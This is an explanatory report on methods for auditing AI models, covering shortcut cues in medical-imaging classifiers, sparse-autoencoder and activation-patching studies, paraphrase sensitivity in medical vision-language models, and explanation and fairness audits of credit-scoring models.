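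Many of these tests use a second model to write the descriptions, draw the pictures or judge the answers, and that model's errors can affect the results. For example, if the hiring software marks people down for dim lighting, and the image generator usually makes blurred recordings dim as well, blur could look like the cause of the low scores. A different tool that used the same generator would probably agree, so its agreement would not be independent evidence.

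Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's training data may influence their test of neuron descriptions. Li and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to run SAIA's investigation and to write the prompts for its self-test, so the two instances may share stereotypes. A cue overlooked in the investigation could easily be missing from the test pictures too.

An auditor can reduce the problem by repeating the test with a different generator. Blurring copies of real recordings is better, because the lighting and the applicant stay the same.

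### Why finding nothing proves little

The DeepMind experiment also shows how a search can miss something that is present. No single SAE feature captured harmful intent well, so an auditor who looked only at features might have concluded that the model did not represent it. The linear probe, using the same activations, detected it almost perfectly.

How much a clean result is worth depends on how often the tool finds faults that exist. Suppose that 30% of hiring models rely on an improper cue and that the tool never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model has such a fault after a clean result is

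0.3 × (1 − d) / (0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.7)

where d is the share of faults that the tool finds. If d is 80%, the chance falls from 30% to about 8%. If d is 20%, it falls only to about 26%.

Planting faults is the most direct way to estimate d, the share of faults a tool finds, but an auditor needs to plant many. A tool that finds only 86% of faults would still find all 20 planted faults about 5% of the time. The estimate may also be too high for real models, because researchers can only plant faults they have thought of, and those may be the easiest to find.

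## What have these methods found in medical AI?

Researchers plant faults in test models so that they know what an audit should find. In medical AI, they can also study faults that arose by accident, some of them in models with excellent test scores. They can check these models against outside evidence, since a laboratory test or biopsy can often settle whether a patient had the disease.

### X-ray models that learned from the lettering

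In 2020, many groups trained models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. They typically took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the models were recognising where an X-ray came from. To reproduce this setup, they used 408 positive X-rays that other researchers had gathered from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering, would then predict the diagnosis perfectly.

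They trained a common type of image classifier on these data. It did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia, Spain. When they trained on the Spanish data instead, the model again did well on familiar sources and poorly elsewhere, even though its positive and negative images came from the same region. Simpler models showed the same drop. The drop also remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so infections that don't show on X-rays probably do not explain it.

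An outcome audit could have found all of this, but it would not have identified the cues. The team's heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the image edges, the diaphragm and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. These maps are weak evidence by themselves, because the method that produced them also multiplies gradients by pixel differences and may outline shapes regardless of what the network has learned.

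DeGrave and colleagues also trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators changed how opaque the lungs looked, which is a real sign of disease, but they also added or removed letters and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered X-rays to the opposite class.

The researchers then used causal interventions to test single cues. They swapped the side markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray and left everything else alone. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, making the predicted odds about a million times higher, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score by more. Moving a patient's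 shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

Some shortcuts still work at new hospitals. The researchers found that a network could learn to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction of the X-ray beam, and could still recognise it in images from other hospitals. If more men than women tested positive at both hospitals, a classifier could use sex as a cue and pass the external test. The team concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of disease. However, they showed only that the COVID-19 classifiers could have used sex and beam direction as shortcuts, and did not measure how much they did.

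DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained the models they audited. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, other groups had published instructions for building their models but not the trained models, so the team made hundreds of variations. The findings therefore apply to the other groups' models only by inference from the similar data and methods.

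Auditors can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes detectors for individual cues, such as sharpness. If a detector can tell positive from negative X-rays, its cue is a shortcut in that dataset. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a dataset that computer scientists had assembled, and none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain shortcuts that the detectors didn't cover.

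### Five skin-cancer classifiers and two dermatologists

Letters and arrows occupy definite places, so a heat map can point to them. In skin images, cues such as colour and texture overlap or spread over the whole picture. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, therefore used counterfactual images. These are altered copies of a picture that show what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The journal version appeared in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). The audit had four steps:

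1. An image generator made two versions of each picture, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. The researchers trained the generator to change only what moved the score in the intended direction.
2. They discarded pairs that did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold, and those with visible defects.
3. Two dermatologists, working separately and without knowing which version was which, judged which looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.
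4. The researchers counted how often each difference appeared, and in which direction.

The researchers applied this method to five classifiers. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic model, ModelDerm comes from a 2018 study, and SIIM-ISIC is modeled on the winning entry in a 2020 competition. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are consumer smartphone apps. The dermatologists examined thousands of images, some from ordinary cameras and some from dermatoscopes, which magnify the skin. The table gives some of the results.

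| Difference in the image | Effect on the classifiers | Medical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope images | A recognised sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | A recognised sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | More benign or more malignant, depending on the classifier | Possibly a sign of age or sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
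| Pinker image | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma | None; probably lighting or camera settings |
| Darker surrounding skin in ordinary photographs | More malignant | No established use in diagnosis |

The classifiers used many of the same signs as dermatologists, along with others that may have nothing to do with cancer. In one case, Scanoma mistook a benign lesion for melanoma partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves.

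DeGrave and colleagues checked the finding about pinkness separately, without a generator, by using a program to shift the colours of 20,260 dermatoscope images by fixed amounts. The scores moved in the directions that the counterfactual images had suggested, and the largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change a patient's result. They did not check most of the other cues this way, because no existing technique could reliably change a feature such as a pigment pattern without altering the rest of the lesion.

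The result for darker skin is harder to interpret. It was most prominent in SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. The generators may not separate skin tone from lighting, so it is unclear from the images which one affected the classifiers. The researchers consider both possibilities worrying. Camera makers often tune their products for light skin, so a response to lighting could still disadvantage people with dark skin. An outcome audit by skin tone could measure that disadvantage directly if the auditor had enough diagnosed images of each tone.

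The counts are also only a rough guide to importance, because an obvious cue will appear in the dermatologists' notes more often than a subtle one that changes the score more. The dermatologists could report only differences that they noticed and could describe.

### Labelling skin images with medical concepts

Asking dermatologists to describe thousands of images is slow. Kim, Gadgil and colleagues trained MONET, a model that labels skin images automatically, on 105,550 such images paired with text from the medical literature (*Fostering transparent medical image AI via an image-text foundation model*, 2023). *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* (2026) describes it as a CLIP-style model. A user can enter a term such as "ulcer" and see how closely each image matches it, even if nobody has labelled the images for ulcers.

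Such labels let an auditor examine the data as well as the model. Suppose MONET finds pen marks in 300 of 1,000 photographs of melanoma and in 100 of 1,000 photographs of harmless lesions. Three out of four marked photographs show melanoma, so a classifier could learn to treat ink as a sign of melanoma. The auditor could also compare the images a classifier gets wrong with those it gets right, to see which concepts are more common among the errors. Kim and colleagues used the labels to build classifiers that are interpretable by design, too.

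Board-certified dermatologists checked the labels, and the 2023 preprint reports that MONET outperformed models trained on images with hand-labelled concepts. The final version, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, reports only that MONET was competitive with those models. An auditor would still need to check a sample of labels for each concept, since a mistaken label could hide a shortcut or suggest one that doesn't exist. Also, a concept that is common among a classifier's errors may not have caused them.

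Su-In Lee and Alex DeGrave worked on all three audits, according to the papers and the Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024). Lee was the senior author of the COVID-19 audit and a co-author of the other two. Because of this overlap, the audits are not three independent confirmations that the approach works.

### Why nobody could find the cue for race

MONET can label only what the medical literature has words for. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found a cue that nobody could name. The researchers trained models to predict patients' recorded race from medical images, which doctors cannot do by looking. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of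 0.5. The models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. These results include tests on data from other hospitals.

The researchers then tested possible explanations one at a time. To check whether the models were using body-mass index, breast density or the pattern of diseases, they measured how well each alone predicted race. All three predicted it poorly, with an AUC of 0.55 for body-mass index and 0.61 for each of the other two. The models could still predict race when the researchers removed fine detail from the images, kept only the fine detail, or covered different parts of the body.

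The usual tools failed because the information seemed to be present almost everywhere in the image. A heat map is useful when a cue has a location, and removing a cue is informative when no other part of the image carries the same information. Here, no single removal had much effect. A counterfactual image would not help much either if the people examining it could not see or describe the difference.

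DREAM, a later framework that Stanford lists among its researchers' publications, addresses the same problem. The signals its developers identified account for about 15% of performance at predicting race in radiology and about 42% at predicting sex in dermatology, so most of the performance on both tasks remains unexplained.

Gichoya and colleagues showed that models can recover a patient's race from medical images, but they did not show that diagnostic models rely on this information. An auditor would have to test a pneumonia model directly to find out whether it does, and a clean intervention is hard to design without knowing which image features reveal race.

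### Medical features in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might find cues like these without anyone having to suggest them, but so far researchers have mostly used them on medical models to recover concepts that doctors already know. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, trained one on MedCLIP, a model that matches chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. The SAE has 8,192 features for a layer of 512 neurons, although 30% of the features were never active. The researchers calculated how strongly each feature correlated with each medical finding, converted the correlations into shares that add up to 1, and computed the entropy:

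H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share for finding j. A feature that tracked a single finding would have an entropy of zero. The average was 2.38 for MedCLIP's own neurons and 2.25 for the SAE features, equivalent to an even spread over about 5.2 (2^2.38) and 4.8 (2^2.25) findings. By this measure, the SAE separated the findings only slightly better.

The second test used MedGemma, a medical vision-language model from Google, to name the features and then pick out the X-rays that matched each name. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The SAE's features produced 21 different names with an accuracy above 70%, compared with two for the original neurons. The SAE had many more units, which explains some of this difference, but its accuracies also tended to be higher. The most accurate name, which described severe fluid in the lungs with trapped air, reached 82%. No medical experts checked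 the names.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, worked on a larger scale, with 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. They trained SAEs on the activations of BiomedParse, a medical image model, and DINOv3, a general one. With only ten features, they report recovering 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance at classifying anatomy. This figure is less impressive than it looks. The full performance was an AUC of 0.907, and guessing would already "recover" 55% of that. Counting only performance above guessing, the ten features recovered about 73%:

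(0.878 × 0.907 − 0.5) / (0.907 − 0.5) = 0.73

They also asked MedGemma to describe the 100 clearest features of each model. A separate instance of MedGemma then picked the right description from five for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's, compared with 20 expected by chance. DINOv3, a general model with no special medical training, thus had the more recognisable features. The scans did not include disease, so the descriptions cover only organs, scan types and viewing angles, and no clinician reviewed them.

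As a control, Wesp and colleagues used a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. An SAE reconstructed its activations almost as well as the trained model's, explaining up to 91.5% of the variation, but the AUC for anatomy never exceeded 0.651. An auditor should therefore not take good reconstruction as a sign that the features mean anything.

Two other works from 2025 extend the approach. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They found features for tubes, pacemakers, fluid around the lungs and changes since an earlier scan, but using these features to steer the reports had mixed success. SemanticLens, by Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, uses a model such as CLIP to place a network's components on a map of meanings that users can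 search with text. The developers found components of a melanoma classifier that were tied to spurious cues. They also compared its components with the ABCDE rule, which doctors use to assess a mole's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. Comparing the model with a stated medical standard is closer to an audit than listing its features.

### When rewording a question changes the answer

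A medical vision-language model may answer "no" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "yes" to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?", although the two questions mean the same thing. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and 92,856 rewordings of those questions. On the American images, the share of rewordings that reversed the answer ranged from 3.3% for a specially trained version of MedGemma to 36.8% for RadFM, another radiology model.

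Language models wrote the rewordings and checked that each kept the original meaning. When a second model reviewed 500 pairs, it disagreed with the first on 42, or 8.4%. This rate is higher than the lowest flip rates, so for the most consistent models, many of the flips could come from rewordings that slightly changed the question's meaning.

Consistency can also be a bad sign, because a model that ignores the picture is less likely to change its answer. To test for this, the researchers replaced each X-ray with a plain grey image in one test and with a different patient's X-ray in another.

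| | MedGemma-4B | MedGemma-27B | CheXagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 18.2% | 9.4% | 28.1% |
| Same answer with a grey image | 66.4% | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Different answer with another patient's X-ray | 30.8% | 19.6% | 26.4% |

Sadanandan and Behzadan see a trade-off between consistency and use of the image. MedGemma-27B fits this pattern, but CheXagent flips more often than MedGemma-4B and also seems to use the image less. In the paper's main results, which use a different set of questions, MedGemma-27B flips more often than MedGemma-4B (10.6% against 6.7%). The evidence for a general trade-off is therefore weak. It is still worrying that a model can give the same answer 85% of the time without the patient's X-ray, though some agreement is expected when the only answers are "yes" and "no".

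To find a cause, the researchers applied a published SAE to MedGemma-4B and studied 158 clear flips. The activation of one feature, number 3818, often differed greatly between the two wordings. It was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?". It was also high for a formal question containing "evidence" and low for a casual one containing the same word, so the feature seems to track formality. When it was active, the model tended to answer more cautiously.

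They then removed the feature's change from the activations for the reworded question:

x_patched = x_reworded − Δf · d

Δf is the difference in the feature's activation between the two wordings, and d is the feature's direction. The researchers measured the effect on the margin, which is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". On average, the intervention undid 44.8% of the shift in the margin, but it reversed only 23 of the 158 flips. For example, if rewording moves the margin from 1 to −2, undoing 45% of the shift brings it back only to −0.65, so the answer is still "no".

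Setting the feature to zero for every question reduced the flip rate on the American X-rays from 15.6% to 10.8% and accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Clamping random features had no effect. On the Spanish X-rays, which the researchers had not used to find the feature, the flip rate fell from 42.4% to 33.8%. But rewriting every question in one fixed form, which requires no access to the model's internals, cut the American flip rate to 12.4% and reduced accuracy by less. Searching the model's internals partly explained the flips, and a hospital could get about two-thirds of the reduction in flips without it.

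### Research models and products

Of these studies, the dermatology audit comes closest to testing products, as it included two consumer apps. It also examined an older version of ModelDerm, but the researchers could not obtain the later version that had European approval. The developers of several other prominent skin classifiers declined to share their models' weights. For auditors without legal powers, getting access to models may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the limits of auditing methods.

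The other studies concern research models, or general models that a developer could build into a product. The COVID-19 classifiers were reconstructions of X-ray classifiers that mostly never became useful tools. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a review that found a lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. The SAE studies and PSF-Med used stored scans and did not observe clinicians at work. US regulators have cleared hundreds of devices that classify medical images, but none of these studies shows how common shortcuts are in those devices.

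### Should doctors have explanations or better tests?

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee concluded that explanation should be a prerequisite for using AI models in clinics. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued against such a requirement in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, because they consider current methods too unreliable to support decisions about individual patients. A heat map may highlight part of a lung, but the doctor still has to guess whether the model responded to an opacity, the outline of the heart or some texture that no human would notice. The doctor may assume that the model found what a doctor would have looked for, and trust a wrong answer more. Ghassemi and colleagues would instead test models thoroughly, both where developers built them and elsewhere. Doctors already rely on clinical trials in this way when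 they prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands.

Later researchers share part of this concern. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026) warns that heat maps are hard to interpret and that confirmation bias may lead people to overestimate a model. It proposes counterfactual images of tissue as a better kind of explanation, whereas Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on testing.

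External testing can also miss shortcuts. The COVID-19 audit found some that work equally well at a new hospital, so a model could pass an external test for the wrong reasons. Comparing results within each sex and each type of X-ray can catch shortcuts based on cues that the hospital records, but not those based on a cue that nobody has thought of.

Another reply is that an audit does not depend on a single explanation. In the dermatology study, two specialists examined thousands of images for patterns in the classifier's behaviour, so one misleading picture matters less. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, argued in an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that medical classifiers need this kind of vetting. Her team also suggested that developers could use the method to find faults before paying for trials at several hospitals. Most of the objection remains,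 because a doctor who knows how a classifier usually behaves still does not know whether it is right about a particular patient.

The two approaches can also work together in practice. Few hospitals would think to test a skin classifier under slightly pinker light. The counterfactual images gave the researchers a reason to try it, and an ordinary test on 20,260 images then confirmed that the classifier's scores changed.

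## What can they show about AI in lending and banking?

A lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Auditors of credit models therefore have less outside evidence to check against than auditors of skin classifiers, who can use biopsy results.

Banks use AI to score loan applicants, detect fraud, trade and monitor compliance, according to Tatsat and Shater of Barclays. Language models can process complaints, company reports and financial news. Credit scoring relies mostly on tabular data, where each applicant is a row of numbers and categories. One digital lender in Southern Europe records people's income, debts, late payments and psychometric test results, as well as how often they open its app and how much they shop online. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that credit scoring will count as a high-risk use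 of AI in the European Union from December 2027.

An auditor needs to know how much each column of a table affected the decision. The columns already have names, so the auditor doesn't need a tool like MAIA to find out what they stand for.

### Two ways to explain a rejected application

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score 60 or more. One applicant earns €24,000 a year, pays €800 a month towards debts and scores 30. A typical applicant earns €36,000, pays €400 and scores 70. An auditor scores both applications, then swaps their debt payments and scores the two new versions.

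| Income | Monthly debt payments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| €36,000 | €400 | 70 |
| €24,000 | €400 | 60 |
| €36,000 | €800 | 50 |
| €24,000 | €800 | 30 |

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the 40-point difference between the inputs. If the auditor starts with the typical applicant and changes the income first, the score falls by 10 points for income and then by 30 for debt. If the auditor changes the debt first, it falls by 20 for each. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders, which is −15 for income and −25 for debt. For n inputs, the formula is

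φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't include input i. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have typical ones. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. A model with 38 inputs has about 275 billion possible mixtures of applicant and typical values, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample of them.

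A counterfactual explanation, like the altered skin images, shows a small change that would have reversed the decision. Cutting the debt payments to €400 raises the score to 60, so the lender would have approved the loan. Raising the income to €36,000 gives a score of only 50. The applicant can act on a counterfactual more easily than on a list of Shapley values, which attribute 15 points to income but don't show that a typical income would not have been enough. There may be many counterfactuals, however. A smaller cut in debt payments combined with a modest pay rise might also work, so the program needs a rule for deciding which change is smallest.

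### When inputs are related

Both methods become harder to interpret when inputs are correlated. Suppose the lender also records monthly salary deposits. To calculate Shapley values, the program might combine the applicant's annual income of €24,000 with a typical applicant's deposits of €3,000 a month, which add up to €36,000 a year. Few real people would have such a record, and the training data may have included none, so the model's score for it could be meaningless.

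The program can instead fill in the missing inputs with values that are common among people who share the known ones. This avoids unrealistic applicants, but it can assign importance to an input that the model ignores. Suppose a model uses only income and scores this applicant 40 instead of the typical 70. If people in the applicant's postcode tend to earn less, knowing the postcode alone might lower the expected score to 60. Revealing postcode first then gives changes of −10 for postcode and −20 for income, while revealing income first gives −30 for income and zero for postcode. The average for postcode is −5, although the model never uses it. An auditor therefore needs to know how the lender's program filled in the missing values before interpreting a result for postcode.

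Counterfactuals can also mislead when they change one input but not the inputs related to it. An applicant who pays off a loan with savings reduces both the debt and the savings, so changing the debt alone may describe something the applicant cannot do. Changing the recorded sex on an application may leave the score the same if the model can infer sex from the applicant's occupation.

One way to test such explanations is to use a model with known behaviour. Damiano Brigo of Imperial College London and his colleagues trained neural networks on synthetic data from the Heston model, a standard mathematical model of option prices. According to EIN Presswire's *Interpretability in deep learning for finance* (2026), a press release about the study, methods that approximate the network around a single prediction often gave unstable or financially odd explanations, while Shapley values consistently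 highlighted the inputs expected from the theory. This is encouraging for option pricing, but there is no comparable theory of why people repay loans to test explanations against.

An auditor can calculate Shapley values and counterfactuals from a model's scores alone. They are useful evidence, but they are not internal audit evidence.

### An outcome audit of 20,000 loan applications

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) tested several models on 20,000 anonymised applications to the Southern European lender. About 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. The lender did not record ethnicity, so Alcarva used surnames and clusters of postcodes to infer which applicants belonged to a disadvantaged group, Group A. Alcarva warns that this proxy contains errors and may itself be biased.

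The simplest model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of default. It approved members of Group A 5.7 percentage points less often than other applicants, and the paper gives a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67. Among people who repaid, the gap was 16.5 points. Alcarva writes that the model did not use group membership as an input and concludes that income, credit use and online behaviour indirectly revealed it. A neural network predicted default better, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734, but its disparate-impact ratio was lower, at 0.58.

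The study also tested three repairs. Giving some training examples more weight raised the logistic regression's ratio to 0.85 and lowered its AUC to 0.723. Another repair trained a second model to predict the group from the first model's internal representation, and penalised the first model when the predictions were accurate. This gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765. Adjusting borderline decisions raised the neural network's ratio to 0.81 without retraining.

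Two inconsistencies in the preprint make these results less certain. One is that its list of coefficients for the final logistic regression includes the group (+0.36). If the group was an input after all, it would raise the predicted odds of default by 43% for otherwise identical applicants, and the disparity would not have to come from other inputs.

The approval rates are also hard to reconcile. A gap of 5.7 points and a ratio of 0.67 imply

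approval rate of other applicants = 0.057 / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 17%

and about 12% for Group A. In the study, approving an applicant means predicting that the person will repay. If the model approved at most 17% of people and only 15.2% defaulted, it could have been right about no more than a third of them. The paper reports an accuracy of 78.5%. With approval rates near 80%, which would fit that accuracy better, a gap of 5.7 points would produce a ratio of about 0.93, well above the four-fifths threshold. A peer-reviewed version has appeared in the journal *Risks*, and an auditor would want the approval counts for each group before relying on either figure.

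Even a correct ratio of 0.67 would not show whether the lender discriminated. The French banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR (2026), distinguishes disparity from discrimination, and finding discrimination requires a judgement about norms and context.

### What looking inside the credit model would add

An internal examination could show how the disparity arises. In the logistic regression this is fairly easy, because the average difference in the log odds of default between the groups is a simple sum:

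difference = Σ βⱼ × (average of input j in Group A − average in the other group)

Here βⱼ is the coefficient of input j. The debt-to-income ratio has a coefficient of 1.43, so if Group A's average ratio were 0.2 higher on the model's scale, this input would add about 0.29 to the difference. The auditor could then check whether the ratio also predicts default within each group. If it does, the lender has a reason to use it beyond what it indicates about group membership, though that reason may not be good enough.

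Alcarva's neural network has two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 neurons, so no single coefficient describes an input's effect. An auditor could test whether a probe can predict group membership from the second layer's 32 activations, remove the direction the probe uses, and score the applications again. If the approval gap shrinks and default predictions stay as accurate, the network was using group information it did not need. If the predictions get worse, the lender will probably argue that this information helps it judge risk. Alcarva did not run this test on the trained network, although the repair with a second model relies on a similar idea.

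### The Discover study of a fair-lending task

Language models have far more components than this network, and their inputs do not come in named columns. Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, looked for the components that matter in GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model from OpenAI. All three worked at Discover Financial Services, an American lender, but they used no customer data.

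The task was to recognise complaints that might involve a breach of fair-lending laws. A lender might want to find these in records of calls so that its staff can review them. In one of the eight test prompts, a customer complains that the lender refused a payment plan because the customer was unemployed. The prompt then asks whether this is a violation. A language model gives each possible next word a score called a logit, and the researchers measured

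logit difference = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

The average was 0.81, which made "Yes" about 2.26 times as likely as "No". But the correct answer to all eight prompts was "Yes", so a model that favoured "Yes" whatever the complaint would have done just as well. GPT-2 Small also gave the two answers a combined probability of only about 4% to 5%, so it was hardly answering the question.

Golgoon and colleagues first used direct logit attribution. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every layer also has a block of neurons. Each head and block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the model calculates the logits from the final total. Apart from a rescaling step, which the method treats as fixed, the logit difference is therefore a sum of separate contributions:

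contribution of a component = its output · (direction for "Yes" − direction for "No")

Heads 6.3, 8.9 and 11.4 contributed most towards "Yes", while 0.6, 10.7 and 11.0 contributed most towards "No" (6.3 means layer 6, head 3, both counted from zero). Blocks of neurons in layers 2 and 4 also contributed strongly towards "Yes".

Direct logit attribution misses indirect effects. If a head in an early layer detects the word "unemployment" and passes the information to a later head, which raises the score for "Yes", the method would attribute the whole increase to the later head.

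### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching can find such indirect effects because it changes one activation and lets the rest of the model respond. Golgoon and colleagues used a new task for this. In the "clean" prompt, James has a credit score of 600 and qualifies for a loan of $80,000. Mary has a score of 800 and the same income but qualifies for only $40,000. The prompt asks whether this is a gender-based violation. The "corrupted" prompt replaces Mary with Joe and "she" with "he", so the right answer changes from "Yes" to "No". The procedure is as follows:

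1. Run the model on the clean prompt, and save its activations and the logit difference.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the clean run. Let the model recalculate everything that comes after it.
4. Calculate how much of the original difference the replacement restored.
5. Repeat this for other activations and average the results over several pairs of prompts.

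restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The average logit difference was 0.089 for the clean prompts and −0.115 for the corrupted ones. If replacing one head's output raised the corrupted average to −0.013, the restored share would be 0.102 / 0.204, or 0.5. A negative share means the replacement pushed the answer further towards "No".

The activations that mattered most were at the second person's name, the word "She", the word "gender" and the end of the prompt. Information about the name began to reach the end of the prompt around layers 5 and 6. Heads 10.2, 10.7 and 11.3 had large positive effects, and heads 9.6 and 10.6 had large negative ones. When the researchers replaced different parts of the heads separately, they found that head 10.2 mattered because of the information it passed on, not because of which tokens it attended to.

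The causal evidence is better than in the first task, but it comes from only four pairs of prompts, and the differences are tiny. In one clean prompt, the logit difference was 0.010, which made "Yes" about 1% more likely than "No". The prompts never varied the loans or credit scores, so the heads may only have detected that a woman's name appeared with a question about gender. A useful control would give Mary the larger loan. If the model still favoured "Yes" because of the same heads, those heads would not be detecting unfair treatment.

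Head 10.7 pushed towards "No" in the first task and towards "Yes" in the second. These results may be consistent, because the tasks and methods differed, but an auditor could not label the head a "violation head" and expect the label to hold for other complaints.

### From GPT-2 Small to a real lender

A lender could apply the same procedure to any model whose weights it has, but it could not reuse the list of heads, since another model would have different ones. The number of runs also grows with the number of layers and the length of the text. Golgoon and colleagues patched the residual stream at the start of each of 12 layers and at each of 61 positions, which took 732 runs for each pair of prompts. Patching a larger model on a whole loan file would take many more, although an auditor could test groups of activations first.

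The researchers describe their paper as a first step and suggest repeating the work on larger open models, with prompts that produce bigger logit differences. This may not succeed, since some strategies that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's overview of the field. Outside auditors would also need access to the models. Golgoon and colleagues, for example, could not practically study BloombergGPT, a language model trained on financial data, because its developer had not released it.

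The study also concerned a model that sorts complaints rather than one that approves loans, so even a complete explanation of how it recognised complaints would not show whether the lender's credit model treated women fairly.

### The Barclays experiments

Tatsat and Shater also tried activation patching on GPT-2 Small, using statements about finance such as "when interest rates rise, bond prices generally tend to" and comparing "fall" with "rise" as the next word. Heads 8.5, 10.5 and 10.7 supported the right answers, while 9.4 and 9.6 worked against them. Heads 10.7 and 9.6 had the same directions of effect in the Discover patching study. These two heads may have some role in financial text, as Tatsat and Shater's idea of partly shared circuits would suggest, or they may affect many kinds of prompt. Neither study included a non-financial task to help distinguish between these explanations.

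Most of the other experiments used SAE features in Google's Gemma models. To name each of 16,384 features, the researchers asked Gemma what the word "X" means while amplifying that feature at the position of the X. For feature 471, Gemma described credit or financial risk, so the researchers tested whether amplifying it would help Gemma classify financial news.

People had sorted the sentences into five categories, from very negative to very positive, according to what the news meant for a company's finances and its ability to repay debt. Without steering, Gemma-2B correctly classified 654 very positive sentences but called another 769 somewhat positive. Amplifying feature 471 raised the number of correct answers to 953 and reduced the number of these mistakes to 473. It also reduced the number of neutral sentences that the model called somewhat positive from 132 to 36.

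This is the largest experiment in the paper, and the change is substantial. However, the researchers report no control in which they amplified an unrelated feature, so steering may have made Gemma use the extreme categories more often for reasons that have little to do with credit risk. They also do not report whether a better prompt, such as one asking for a credit analyst's view, would have worked equally well. In a separate example, steering a similar feature changed the rating of a single sentence about falling revenue and secure financing from 3 to 4, but one example is weak evidence of how reliable the method is.

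To detect bias, Tatsat and Shater looked for features that were highly active on invented biased statements about borrowers. They then calculated a bias ratio, the percentage of active features that were related to bias, and flagged text whose ratio exceeded a threshold.

| Invented loan text, shortened | Bias ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single mother with irregular income, so high risk | 0.405 | Flagged |
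| Men in this age group repay more responsibly than women | 0.395 | Flagged |
| Denied because female entrepreneurs often default | 0.364 | Flagged |
| Stable job and good credit score | 0.283 | Approved |
| Assessed on income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.250 | Approved |

A simple search for words such as "mother", "female" and "male" would have sorted these five sentences the same way. A harder test would include a note that mentions an applicant's sex but gives a sound reason for the decision. The ratio also measures the language of the text rather than the fairness of the lending, so an employee who rejected every woman could write "assessed on income" each time and never trigger the alert.

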